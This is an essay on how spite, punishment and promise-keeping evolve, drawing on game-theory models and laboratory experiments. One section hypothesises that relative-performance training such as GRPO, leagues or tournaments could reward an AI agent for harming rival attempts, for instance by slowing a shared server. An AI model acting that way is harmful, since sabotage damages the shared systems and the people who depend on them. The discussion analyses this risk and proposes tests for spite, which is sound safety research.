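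The bystanders do better than the agent that gives up points to harm a rival. In the group of 4, each of the two bystanders has three rivals who lose 6 points in total, so its lead over their average grows by 2 without losing any points itself.

If the harm takes h from every rival, their average falls by h and the agent's lead over that average changes by h − c. This change doesn't depend on N, so the harm increases the lead whenever h exceeds c, even among thousands of agents. If the harm hits only some rivals, it increases the lead when h times the share of rivals hit exceeds c. With the same numbers, an agent has to hit more than a fifth of its rivals to gain.

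| Number of agents | Change in lead from harming one rival | Change in lead from harming every rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | +0.67 | +4 |
| 6 | 0 | +4 |
| 10 | −0.44 | +4 |
| 100 | −0.95 | +4 |

N is the number of agents that compete with each other, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. Male fig wasps, for instance, compete for the females inside a single fig. Patel and colleagues derive the same inequality for harm aimed at random members of a population, and classify such harm as selfish. They also adapt the territory model from Knowlton and Parker (1979), *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*. In their version, the best territory size is inversely proportional to the number of competitors.

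If selection keeps only the top scorer, however, harming rivals directly raises an agent's chance of coming first, as Macé and colleagues note. Suppose an agent has 20 points, the leader has 23 and ninety-eight others have fewer than 15. If the agent gives up 1 point to remove 5 from the leader, it wins by 19 to 18, although the average score of its rivals barely changes. Removing 5 points from any other rival would have left it in second place.

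### Comparisons between two agents

Harming others can also be an advantage in a very large population if survival depends on separate one-on-one comparisons, because each comparison involves only two agents (N = 2). *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows this with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource. A Hawk takes the whole resource from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight over it. With a resource worth 1 and a fight that does 2 units of damage, a Hawk gets 1 against a Dove and −1/2 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 1/2 against another Dove.

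Standard models compare each type's average payoff with the population average. Hawks then spread until they make up half the population, where both types average 1/4. Morgan and Steiglitz propose an alternative in which the winner of an encounter can replace the loser. A Hawk beats every Dove it meets by 1 to 0, so Hawks take over completely and end up with −1/2 each. A lone Dove among them would get 0, more than any Hawk gets from another Hawk, but it would still lose to every Hawk it met.

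Even a small weight on the one-on-one result can increase the number of Hawks. In simulations with 1,000 animals, a resource worth 0.4 and a penalty of 0.6 for fighting, the number of Hawks settled at 667 when only the population average counted. It rose to 815 when the one-on-one result had a weight of 10 per cent, and to all 1,000 at 20 per cent. Morgan and Steiglitz expect the weight to be small in nature, but a designer who scores agents by matches won sets it much higher.

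### A preference for rivals to lose

Selection can act on preferences here too. Suppose two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both owners want profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one owner instead wants to maximize her profit minus her rival's. She makes 6 units whatever the rival does. If the rival knows this, its most profitable choice is to cut back to 3 units, and she then earns 18.

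Her extra profit comes from the rival's reaction, so this is the commitment route again. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle (2000) and Possajennikov (2000) used models of how preferences evolve to explain why spiteful preferences can be stable when one agent's actions lower another's payoff, as extra output does here.

If the rival doesn't know about her preference and still makes 4 units, the price falls to 2. She earns 12 and the rival earns 8. Selection on profit alone would now remove her preference, since an ordinary owner would have earned 16. Selection that keeps whichever of the two firms earns more would preserve it, because she gave up 4 to make her rival lose 8. Once both owners have this preference, each makes 6 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

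### Spite in the ultimatum game

Relative selection can also make low offers in the ultimatum game unprofitable. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) simulated agents who play both proposer and responder. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and responders either accept any offer or reject offers of a tenth. The spiteful policy is to offer a tenth and reject offers of a tenth.

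Forber and Smead varied negative assortment, which is how much more often than chance agents meet partners with a different policy. Harming others at a loss to oneself spreads when negative assortment exceeds c/h, the harmer's loss divided by the victim's. Because no agent meets itself, a population of N agents has negative assortment of 1/(N − 1) even if pairing is otherwise random, and substituting this gives the condition above. When a responder rejects an offer of a tenth, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so the threshold is 1/9, which populations of fewer than 10 agents exceed. If the responder rejected an offer of half, both would lose the same amount, so a spiteful responder gains no advantage over someone who makes fair offers.

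Without negative assortment, 71 per cent of simulated populations ended with everyone making and accepting low offers, and 28.5 per cent of all offers were fair. At an assortment of 0.15, no population ended that way, and fair offers rose to 60.6 per cent. Most populations settled into a mixture of spiteful agents, who make low offers but reject them from others, and agents who offer half and accept anything. At 0.30, fair offers fell to 43.7 per cent because the mixture contained more spiteful agents. Since spiteful agents make low offers themselves, their rejections are hard to describe as punishment for unfairness.

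*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) provides similar evidence. It added strategies one at a time to finite populations and found that spite promoted fairness, while altruism inhibited it.

Spite can also persist in a large population if some players are prejudiced. In *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025), prejudiced players offer more to each other and demand less, and they offer less to everyone else and demand more. When the size of this adjustment passes a threshold, spiteful policies jump from rare to about half of the population.

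The threshold is half the gap between the high and low offers, or 0.2 if those offers are 0.5 and 0.1. With an adjustment of 0.15, two prejudiced players with the spiteful policy offer each other 0.25 and demand 0.35, so they never agree. With an adjustment of 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so they trade with each other while still rejecting low offers from outsiders. Their success therefore depends a lot on cooperation within the group. Patra and colleagues found that spite did not rise sharply in a variant with hostility to outsiders but no favouritism.

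Population size mostly had the opposite effect to the one Schaffer described. Above the threshold, spite became more common as the population grew from 10 to 20 to 100. It became less common in larger populations only in the long-run version of the model, under very strong selection. A large population therefore doesn't necessarily prevent spite if agents can recognise and favour their own kind.

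In Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), *Stochastic ultimatum game*, refusals help in a different way. An owner and a worker repeatedly bargain over a resource that shrinks when they agree and recovers when they don't. If the resource grows slowly, spite dominates while it is depleted. The failed deals let it recover, and fair offers then become common. This gives little support to relative selection itself, because the refusals restore a resource that both players use.

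### Comparing AI agents and letting them interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems could become spiteful or vengeful if developers select them on performance relative to other agents. Such selection meets the condition above only if agents can lower their rivals' scores.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6, so training reinforces the first and discourages the last. Since the model writes each answer separately, no answer can change another's score. This means h is zero in the formula, and giving up any score to harm the others brings no advantage.

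That would change if the answers shared something. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task on one server, and one attempt can give up 1 point to slow the server so that each of the others loses 5. Its lead over the others' average would grow by 4 points, so training would reinforce slowing the server. If it gave up 1 point to damage the files of only one other attempt, the others' average would fall by just 5/7 of a point, and its lead would shrink slightly. (GRPO's average includes the attempt itself, which makes these changes smaller but does not reverse them.) A judge that reads all the answers side by side could create a similar incentive, because the model could use one answer to try to discredit the rest.

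In tournaments and leagues, agents compete directly. In a league, developers train a population of agents against each other and copy or keep the ones with good records. If each match gives a point to whoever finishes ahead, every match is a two-agent comparison, however large the league. In a free-for-all where the top five of fifty agents advance, an agent rarely gains by attacking a random rival, but it does gain by damaging something the other forty-nine depend on.

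In zero-sum self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and one side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards harm even without ranking. A chess program that captures a queen improves its own position by as much as it worsens its opponent's. The program loses nothing by doing this harm, so the harm need not be spite in Hamilton's sense. But training never separates doing well from making the opponent do badly.

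Selection continues after training, because developers and users replace systems that perform worse than others. If a bank tests two trading agents on separate copies of old market data and keeps the more profitable one, neither can hurt the other. When both trade in the same live market, however, each can profit from the other's losses, or take a loss to cause the other a larger one.

Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute performance when candidate models interact. This would help in the market, where an agent could no longer gain by giving up 1 to make its rival lose 5, but not in chess, where an agent's own result already depends on its opponent losing. For games like chess, they suggest substituting tasks that teach the same skills, unless the contest is part of a safety method such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

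### Does the agent want to win, or want others to lose?

An agent selected by such a tournament may harm rivals only because it wants to win. If spite is defined by motive, that agent is no more spiteful than a chess player who takes a queen. Its tournament record can't show whether it wants to win or to hurt its rivals. With one opponent, adding 5 points to its own score widens its lead as much as taking 5 from the opponent's, so training rewards both motives alike.

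Behaviour outside the contest can distinguish an agent that wants only to win from one that wants its rival to lose. Once the result is final, the agent could be offered the chance to give up 1 point to make a former rival lose 5. The first kind of agent would keep its point, while the second might give it up. An agent that likes being ahead might give it up too, so the test should also include a target that already has much less than the agent. Only a spiteful agent has a reason to harm that target. Offering the agent a chance to help another at no loss to itself is also informative, because an agent with no interest in others' losses has no reason to refuse.

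Experimenters have used a second game in this way with people. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) studied how people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game divide money in a dictator game, where the other player has no say. Some divided it fairly, and the researchers classify those who did not as spiteful. Someone who keeps the money in the dictator game may only want money, but a person who wanted only money would have accepted the low offers, so it takes both games to identify the group they call spiteful.

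Even then, the fair-minded group may have some spite. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models people who care about money, about how much others have, and about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the model, people reject positive offers only if they are at least somewhat spiteful, and moral concern raises the smallest offer they will accept. But the model treats dislike of having less than others as equivalent to spite, so the result does not show that fair-minded people want others to lose for its own sake.

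Macé and colleagues say that good tests for spite in AI agents still have to be developed. One difficulty is that an agent trained only in contests may treat any new situation as another contest. If it accepts a loss to harm a former rival after the result is final, it may be spiteful, or it may not have understood that scoring has ended. Misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation if the test were repeated with an agent that had shown it understands the scoring, for example by correctly predicting who would win under different rules.

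## Why do people pay to punish and to keep promises?

If the models of deterrence are right, natural selection could have given people a temper that benefits them as a policy, even though each outburst leaves them worse off. Alternatively, people might work out each time whether punishing someone or keeping a promise will benefit them later. The two explanations' predictions differ most for a last encounter that nobody else will hear of, and experimenters have tried to create such encounters in the laboratory since the 1980s.

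### Rejections between strangers

In a typical ultimatum game experiment, players never learn who their partner is and play each partner only once. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report that responders very often reject offers below a quarter of the total. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, write that higher stakes change this little or not at all, and cite an Indonesian experiment in which players divided the equivalent of three months' income.

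Responders reject fewer offers when they believe a computer made them. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (Gröndal, Ask and Winblad, 2024) cites a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues for this finding. Anger could explain it, since a computer has done nothing to be angry about. So could a dislike of having less than others, since no other person gets the larger share.

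People in groups also pay to punish strangers. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), 240 students played the public goods game in groups of four, and each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from its target. The groups changed after every round, so no two players met twice and nobody could gain if a free rider they had fined later contributed more. Even so, 84 per cent of the players fined someone at least once over six rounds. In about three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor fined a below-average one. The participants also said they would be angry at free riders in imagined cases, and Fehr and Gächter concluded that such emotions motivated the fines.

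Some people punish on behalf of others. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, one player decided how to split 100 units with a second player who had nothing, while an observer with 50 units watched. The observer could give up 1 unit to take 3 from the divider. When the divider gave away less than half, 55 per cent of observers punished the divider.

None of this rules out deterrence completely. A responder who will never meet a greedy proposer again may still want to teach them a lesson for the sake of the next responder, and rejecting their offer seems to work. In Fehr and Fischbacher's ultimatum games, ten proposers met a new responder in each of ten rounds, and proposers who had just had an offer rejected raised their next one by 7 per cent of the sum being divided.

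Another experiment tested how far responders care about their own reputation. Over ten games with different proposers, 94 responders stated the smallest share of 10 units they would accept. In one condition, each proposer knew which offers the responder had rejected before. In the other, proposers had no such information. The average minimum was about 3 units when proposers didn't know the responder's record and more than 4 when they did, and 82 per cent of responders set a higher minimum when their record was known. So most responders understood that a reputation for toughness is profitable. But they still demanded about 3 units on average when their record was secret, although a purely calculating responder would have accepted almost any offer.

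### Punishment that its target never discovers

In some rounds of their trust game, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr hid the punishment from the trustee so that it could not teach a lesson. They studied 111 men, who each made decisions in 54 games with different partners. The experimenters then picked one game at random and paid out its result.

To hide the punishment from trustees, Crockett and colleagues multiplied the money that trustees received by a number between 2 and 6, and didn't tell them the number. A trustee with a small final payment therefore couldn't tell whether someone had punished him or the multiplier had been low. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

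They still punished trustees more often for returning nothing than for returning a quarter or a half. The difference had an effect size of 0.61 when the punishment was hidden and 1.08 when the trustee would hear of it (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). They also punished trustees more for choosing to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice for them. Neither generalized spite nor dislike of having less can explain that difference.

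People punished trustees more when the trustees would learn of it. This may show a wish to deter, but Crockett and colleagues point out that it could also be revenge, if the punisher wants the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. Punishers showed less desire for revenge when the trustee had cheated someone else. A few men seemed to act more from spite than from a wish to teach a lesson. They punished trustees who had returned half, the most they could, and spent as much on this when the punishment was hidden as when it was not.

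The men's own explanations were of little use in identifying these motives. On a five-point scale, they rated revenge 1.75 on average as a reason for punishing, and deterrence 3.06. Those who rated deterrence highly spent more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but revenge ratings were unrelated to spending on hidden punishment (0.02). Either the men didn't recognise the motive or they didn't want to admit it. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) found a similar reluctance in a survey of 940 people about criminal punishment, where making offenders suffer was not the most common first choice of aim.

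### Refusing money when it hurts nobody

Punishing someone in secret still makes the wrongdoer poorer, but rejecting an offer in an impunity game does not. The responder loses their share and the proposer keeps theirs, so revenge gives no reason to reject. Disliking having less than the proposer gives no reason either. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α is the strength of that dislike, accepting 2 dollars out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth −8α, so accepting is better however large α is. The only people with a reason to reject are those who want to express their anger or who follow a rule against taking such offers.

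In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in an ordinary ultimatum game. The rejection rate was about the same in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer would never find out. The researchers took this as support for Frank's idea that emotions commit people to behave consistently, whatever the immediate consequences.

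Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that participants in the earlier experiment had felt watched, because they had handed their decisions to an experimenter in envelopes and later got the envelopes back. In a new version with 427 Chinese students, each student picked an envelope containing an offer and the cash, took it into a cubicle, and either pocketed the money or left it inside before sealing the envelope and dropping it into a ballot box. Some students were alone in the cubicle, and an experimenter watched the others.

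Most of the students were offered 2 yuan out of 10. With an experimenter watching, 58.3 per cent rejected the offer even though the proposer would never know. Among students who were alone, 31.3 per cent did, so concern about what the experimenter might think seems to account for nearly half of the rejections made when the experimenter was present. But almost a third still gave up the money when nobody could know. The sum was tiny, and some may have misunderstood the game or not cared. Carelessness probably explains only a small part of these rejections, though, because when students in the same private condition answered hypothetical questions, 35.9 per cent refused 2 yuan out of 10 and only 7.6 per cent refused an even split.

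In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) found far fewer such refusals. They objected that earlier experimenters had often used invented proposers, as Ma and colleagues did, whom participants may not have believed were real. In their own experiment, 156 Dutch students played 48 rounds with real partners, half as ultimatum games and half as impunity games. Proposers could offer only half or a fifth of the money. They didn't know which game they were playing, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in either game.

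| Experiment | Ultimatum game | Impunity game, proposer finds out | Impunity game, proposer never finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | 60–70% | 30–40% | About the same |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | – | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, student alone | – | 52.6% | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | – | 6.5% |

The percentages are the shares of unfair offers that responders rejected. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reports that responders rejected offers of 15 yuan or less out of 50 more often in ultimatum games than in impunity games.

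It isn't clear why rejection rates in impunity games differ so much. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the low rates in an earlier experiment to its wording, which didn't mention accepting and rejecting, but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few rejections. Repetition may matter more than wording. Ma's students made one decision with cash in front of them, while the Dutch students played 24 impunity rounds and received unfair offers in about two fifths of them. A person might reject the first insulting offer on principle but no longer care enough to reject the tenth.

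### Anger or a taste for paying people back?

Buskens and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against emotional commitment. Responders rejected far fewer unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, even though they said unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game. Electrodes attached to some responders' faces showed that they frowned slightly more at unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict who would reject. Responders who generally cared about other people's earnings rejected 46 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27 per cent for the more self-interested.

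Gröndal and colleagues found a modest link between anger and rejection. They gave 143 Swedish adults 30 offers, adding insults to the unfair ones. People who described themselves as quick to anger rejected more of the unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between people. The participants' average anger hardly rose during the game, from 3.03 to 3.11 on a scale from 2 to 14. If anger produces rejections, a small amount seems to be enough.

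The commitment account in general could still hold even if Buskens and colleagues are right that responders act on preferences rather than bursts of anger. They count a wish to retaliate against an unfair proposer as a social preference, and think it explains their results better than a wish for equality. In models of indirect evolution, selection can favour such a preference for its strategic value. A person who likes making cheats poorer will punish them in secret, but will take the money in an impunity game, where refusing would not reduce the proposer's share. The results of Buskens and colleagues do count against the stronger version of the account, in which emotions make people refuse whether or not refusing has any effect.

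Fehr and Henrich describe an ultimatum game that supports the same reading. When one responder faced one proposer, the responder rejected an offer of a fifth of the money with a probability of 0.8. With five responders, any of whom could accept the offer, each responder's probability of rejecting it fell to 0.15. A rejection then punishes the proposer only if the other four responders also reject. Responders who believed the others would all reject did so as often as responders in the one-to-one game, so they were willing to pay to make the proposer lose money, but not to reject an offer when it would have no effect.

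### Is it only dislike of having less?

A desire to retaliate is hard to distinguish from a dislike of having less than someone else, because a cheater usually ends up with more than the victim. Raihani and McAuliffe separated the two by varying how much money each person started with. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. One person in each pair could take $0.20 from the other, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the taker's money by $0.30. The table lists the victim's money first.

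| At the start | After the other player takes 0.20 | After the victim punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.60 |

Across all three versions, 24.4 per cent of people punished a partner who took the money and 11.7 per cent punished one who did not. Taking the money made punishment more likely only in the third version, where it left the victim with less than the partner. The victim lost the same 0.20 each time, so Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish in response to inequality, not the loss itself. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which punishing in the third version is worthwhile for anyone with α above one half, because punishing narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.20.

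But victims may not see the three thefts as equally wrong. In the first version, someone with 10 cents takes 20 from a person with 70, and the victim may think this fair enough. In the third, both players start with the same amount and one takes money from the other. A vengeful person could therefore behave just like one who dislikes having less than the other player. Later work, such as Bone and Raihani's *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* (2015), also gives revenge a larger role.

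Neither motive easily explains why some people punished partners who had taken nothing. Those partners had done no wrong and never had more than the punisher. Spite or a wish to get further ahead would explain it, but with such small sums at stake, some people may have pressed the wrong button.

The model in which Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe trace rejections to dislike of having less also implies how low an offer people will accept. Suppose κ is the weight a person gives to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If people value money in proportion to its amount, the smallest offer they accept out of a total of w is

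αw / (1 − κ + 2α)

as long as they would offer at least that much themselves. With 10 dollars and α = 0.5, a person without moral concern accepts offers from 2.50 dollars upwards. If κ is 0.4, the minimum rises to about 3.13. Moral concern makes people stricter because they give less weight to the money they would actually receive.

The two researchers leave reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm, out of their model. The model therefore treats a responder who rejects an offer out of revenge as someone who dislikes having less. When they estimated the model from other games and used it to predict ultimatum games, it predicted fewer rejections than experimenters have usually observed, perhaps because this motive is missing. The model also gives nobody a reason to refuse an offer in an impunity game.

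### Promises to strangers

Many people repay trust even if they have promised nothing. Fehr and Henrich report that between 40 and 60 per cent of people in one-off exchanges return more when their partner has given more, though the partner cannot make them. A similar share keep everything. Reputation increases this generosity, as it does punishment, but is not the only cause of either. In one experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher cite, people helped a stranger in 74 per cent of cases when others would learn of it, and in 37 per cent when nobody would. To show that promises matter, an experiment has to find an effect beyond the generosity people show without them.

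*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment with a two-player game. The first player could end the game, leaving both players with 5 dollars, or trust the second player. The second player could then keep 14 dollars and leave the first with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die. If the second player rolled, the first player won 12 dollars unless the die came up 1. Rolling therefore cost the second player 4 dollars and earned the first player 10 dollars on average.

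When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 second players (44 per cent) chose to roll. This rose to 28 of 42 (67 per cent) when second players could first send a written message. The share of first players who trusted them also rose, from 56 to 74 per cent. Of the 24 second players who promised to roll, 18 did so, compared with 10 of the 18 who made no promise. This last comparison may exaggerate the effect of promising, because people who already intend to roll have less reason not to promise. The rise from 44 to 67 per cent does not have this problem, since the players did not choose whether they could send messages.

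The die also partly hid broken promises, because a first player who received nothing could not tell whether the partner had cheated or had rolled a 1. But if 18 out of 24 partners keep their promise, about 3 of those 18 will roll a 1, so about 3 first players will receive nothing because of bad luck and 6 because of a broken promise. A first player who received nothing would therefore be right to suspect cheating.

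In *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation under double-blind and single-blind payoff procedures*, Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013) repeated the experiment with a payment method that stopped the experimenters from linking anyone to their choice. The results did not differ significantly from the original ones, so promise-keeping held up even when the experimenters could not see who had cheated. In contrast, Ma and colleagues saw rejections fall by almost half when they removed the observer. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that people keep promises more reliably than they carry out threats.

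### Why does a promise bind?

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute promise-keeping to guilt. People dislike disappointing others, and a promise raises what the other person expects. Suppose the first player thinks the partner will roll with probability t, and so expects 10t dollars. If each dollar of disappointment makes the partner feel as bad as losing g dollars, keeping the 14 dollars is worth 14 − 10gt to the partner and rolling is worth 10, so the partner rolls when gt exceeds 0.4. A partner with g = 0.6 would roll if the first player thought the chance of a roll was 0.8, but not if the first player thought it was 0.5.

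If this were the whole explanation, it would not matter who had made the promise. Vanberg tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), using a similar game. Pairs of players exchanged messages, then the experimenter gave half of the players a new partner. The person deciding whether to roll knew about the switch and could read what someone else had told the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so they expected just as much as before.

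People who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 54 per cent of the time when they were given a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same, so the 19-point difference came from having given their own word to that person. Feeling bound by one's word is closer to a commitment disposition than guilt about expectations is, because a person who feels bound would keep a promise even if the other person had stopped believing in it, while a person moved only by guilt might not.

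Inequality doesn't explain Vanberg's result either, because the amounts of money were the same with both partners. A general wish to seem kind doesn't explain it. Selection for being a reliable partner could produce such a disposition, since people benefit from choosing partners who keep their own promises, but they have no reason to care whether those partners keep other people's.

### Habits carried into the laboratory

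Another possible explanation is that people bring habits from ordinary life into experiments. Outside the laboratory, almost everybody they deal with may meet them again or talk about them, so people usually benefit from punishing cheats and keeping promises. They may go on doing so in an experiment even when told that nobody will ever know what they did. On this view, their behaviour in the experiment is a mistake.

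Fehr and Henrich argue against it. After a public goods experiment, they asked 120 participants whether they had believed they would stay anonymous and meet new people in every round, and 96 per cent said yes. People also behave differently when they know they will meet again. When fines are available, they contribute about 95 per cent of their tokens if the group stays the same and between 60 and 70 per cent if it changes. When experimenters made punishing and rewarding five times as expensive, people immediately did less of both, before they could have learned from experience.

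They also doubt that emotions are insensitive to such differences. Of 172 students they asked, about 80 per cent said they would be far angrier if a long-standing partner cheated them than if a stranger did. They argue further that if living in small groups with constantly repeated interactions were enough to produce such habits, other primates should have them too.

These results rule out the crudest version of the habit explanation, in which people don't notice that they are among strangers, but people might still notice and adjust too little. The responders whose minimum fell only to 3 units when their record was secret may have done this. Fehr and Henrich reply that such people should be able to adjust fully, since anyone who can recognise a one-off meeting can stop cooperating in it. But people can believe an experimenter's assurances and still feel uneasy about taking an insulting offer,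 just as they can feel afraid behind the glass at the top of a tall building.

The habit explanation and the commitment account both start from the benefits of reputation, but they differ over what would happen to someone who dropped the habit in private. If the habit explanation is right, punishing in private is a mistake, and a person who punished cheats in public but took the money in secret would do better than one who always punished. If the commitment account is right, others would sooner or later notice that the person's anger or honesty was insincere and treat them accordingly. An experiment in which people refuse money in an empty cubicle can't decide between the two, because nobody gets the chance to notice whether they are sincere.

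Testing Frank's suggestion would take an experiment in two stages. People would first play a private impunity game, or decide whether to keep a promise that nobody could check. Strangers who didn't know the results would then meet them and choose whom to trust and whom to cheat. If the strangers gave better treatment to those who had refused the money or kept their word in private, the disposition would be making up for what those people gave up, as Frank suggested. In the nearest existing evidence, people guess better than chance from photographs who has rejected an unfair offer. This shows that others can detect the disposition to some extent, but not that they detect it well enough to make up for the offers people turn down.

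## Does punishment leave people better off?

People who punish out of anger may benefit themselves or their group, even if they aren't trying to. Experimenters have measured this mostly in public goods games, by comparing groups whose members can fine each other with groups whose members can't. Fines usually raise contributions, but they also destroy money, so the group gains only if the extra contributions are worth more than the fines.

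In the four-player game, each token contributed gains the group 0.6 tokens, and each token spent on a fine costs it 4, counting the 3 that the target loses. Allowing fines therefore changes average earnings per player by

0.6 × (extra tokens contributed) − 4 × (tokens spent on fines)

A token spent on fines has to bring in nearly 7 extra tokens of contributions to break even. The extra contributions can come in later rounds, or from players who contribute to avoid a fine.

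On average, fines lowered players' earnings in the largest experiment on the question. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, had 7,100 people play 360 versions of the game online, in pairs of versions that differed only in whether players could fine each other. In the first wave, fines raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything). In a second wave with new versions, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

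### Ten rounds or fifty

Most of the early experiments lasted ten rounds or fewer. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) suspected that this was too short for the benefits of punishment to appear, so they had fixed groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that among the 207 participants, fines raised contributions by 3.6 tokens out of 20 in the short game and by 9.6 in the long one. Players who could fine each other earned 4.7 tokens a round less than those who couldn't in the short game, but about 3 more in the long game.

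In this game, each token contributed gave the group a net gain of only 0.5 tokens. The extra contributions in the short game therefore added 1.8 tokens per player per round, and fines must have destroyed about 6.5. In the long game, the extra contributions added 4.8 and fines destroyed only about 1.8.

Players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead contributed more in the first ten than players in the short game, and fined each other less. The long game therefore did more than spread the early losses over more rounds. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham account of the study, the possibility of fines was enough to keep most people contributing. This is the deterrence model's best case, in which a threat works and nobody has to carry it out. But the good behaviour didn't last to the end. Earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when some players still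 paid to fine free riders although there was no future round to improve.

### Do the punishers gain?

Even when a group gains from punishment, the members who punish may lose. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 students in Boston play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, and when a match ended, each player got a new anonymous partner. Players could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (3 in some sessions), or defect by taking 1 unit from the partner. Some students could also punish by paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

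When students could also punish, cooperation rose from 21 to 52 per cent of decisions if cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43 to 60 per cent if it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly. The students who punished most tended to earn least, and in one version the five top earners never punished.

Top earners responded to a defection by defecting themselves. This gained them 1 unit, while punishing would have lost them 1, so punishing left a player 2 units worse off than defecting in that round. Punishing could make up the difference only by getting the partner to cooperate afterwards, which it typically failed to do. Some partners punished back. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the punishers had just met more defectors, and found that low earners were also more likely to punish any given defection.

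But these students could not benefit from a reputation, because their partners knew nothing about them when a match began. The deterrence model also predicts that retaliators lose under those conditions. The rise in cooperation suggests that many students cooperated because they feared punishment. If so, the punishers bore the losses from punishing, while the fear of punishment protected everyone, including the students who never punished.

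*When Punishment Pays* objects that the two-player design makes the result inevitable. In a pair, a player can hurt a defector by defecting, so a punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff more adds nothing. In a larger group, someone who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, while a fine can hurt the free rider alone. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, support the claim about pairs. In their two-player game, defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them did not help further, even when one player was stronger than the other.

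Punishment looks more useful among people who deal with many partners. *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) found that generosity towards strangers paid off only if people could punish strangers who had been unhelpful.

### When the target can hit back

In most public goods experiments, players never learn who fined them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players who had been fined could retaliate. Contributors then became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without fines. His earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that cooperation declined both when groups stayed together and when their members changed.

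A longer game might have given these groups time to recover. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested this with 120 students in Melbourne, who played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Ten groups had no fines. In another ten, players could fine each other once per round, and the experimenters reshuffled their identity numbers to prevent revenge in later rounds. In the last ten, players kept their numbers, saw who had fined whom, and could keep fining each other until a stage passed without a fine. The table gives averages per player per round, in tokens.

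| | No fines | Fines, no retaliation | Fines, retaliation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.89 | 12.33 | 12.74 |
| Spent on fines, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.45 | 14.76 | 12.53 |
| Spent on fines, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
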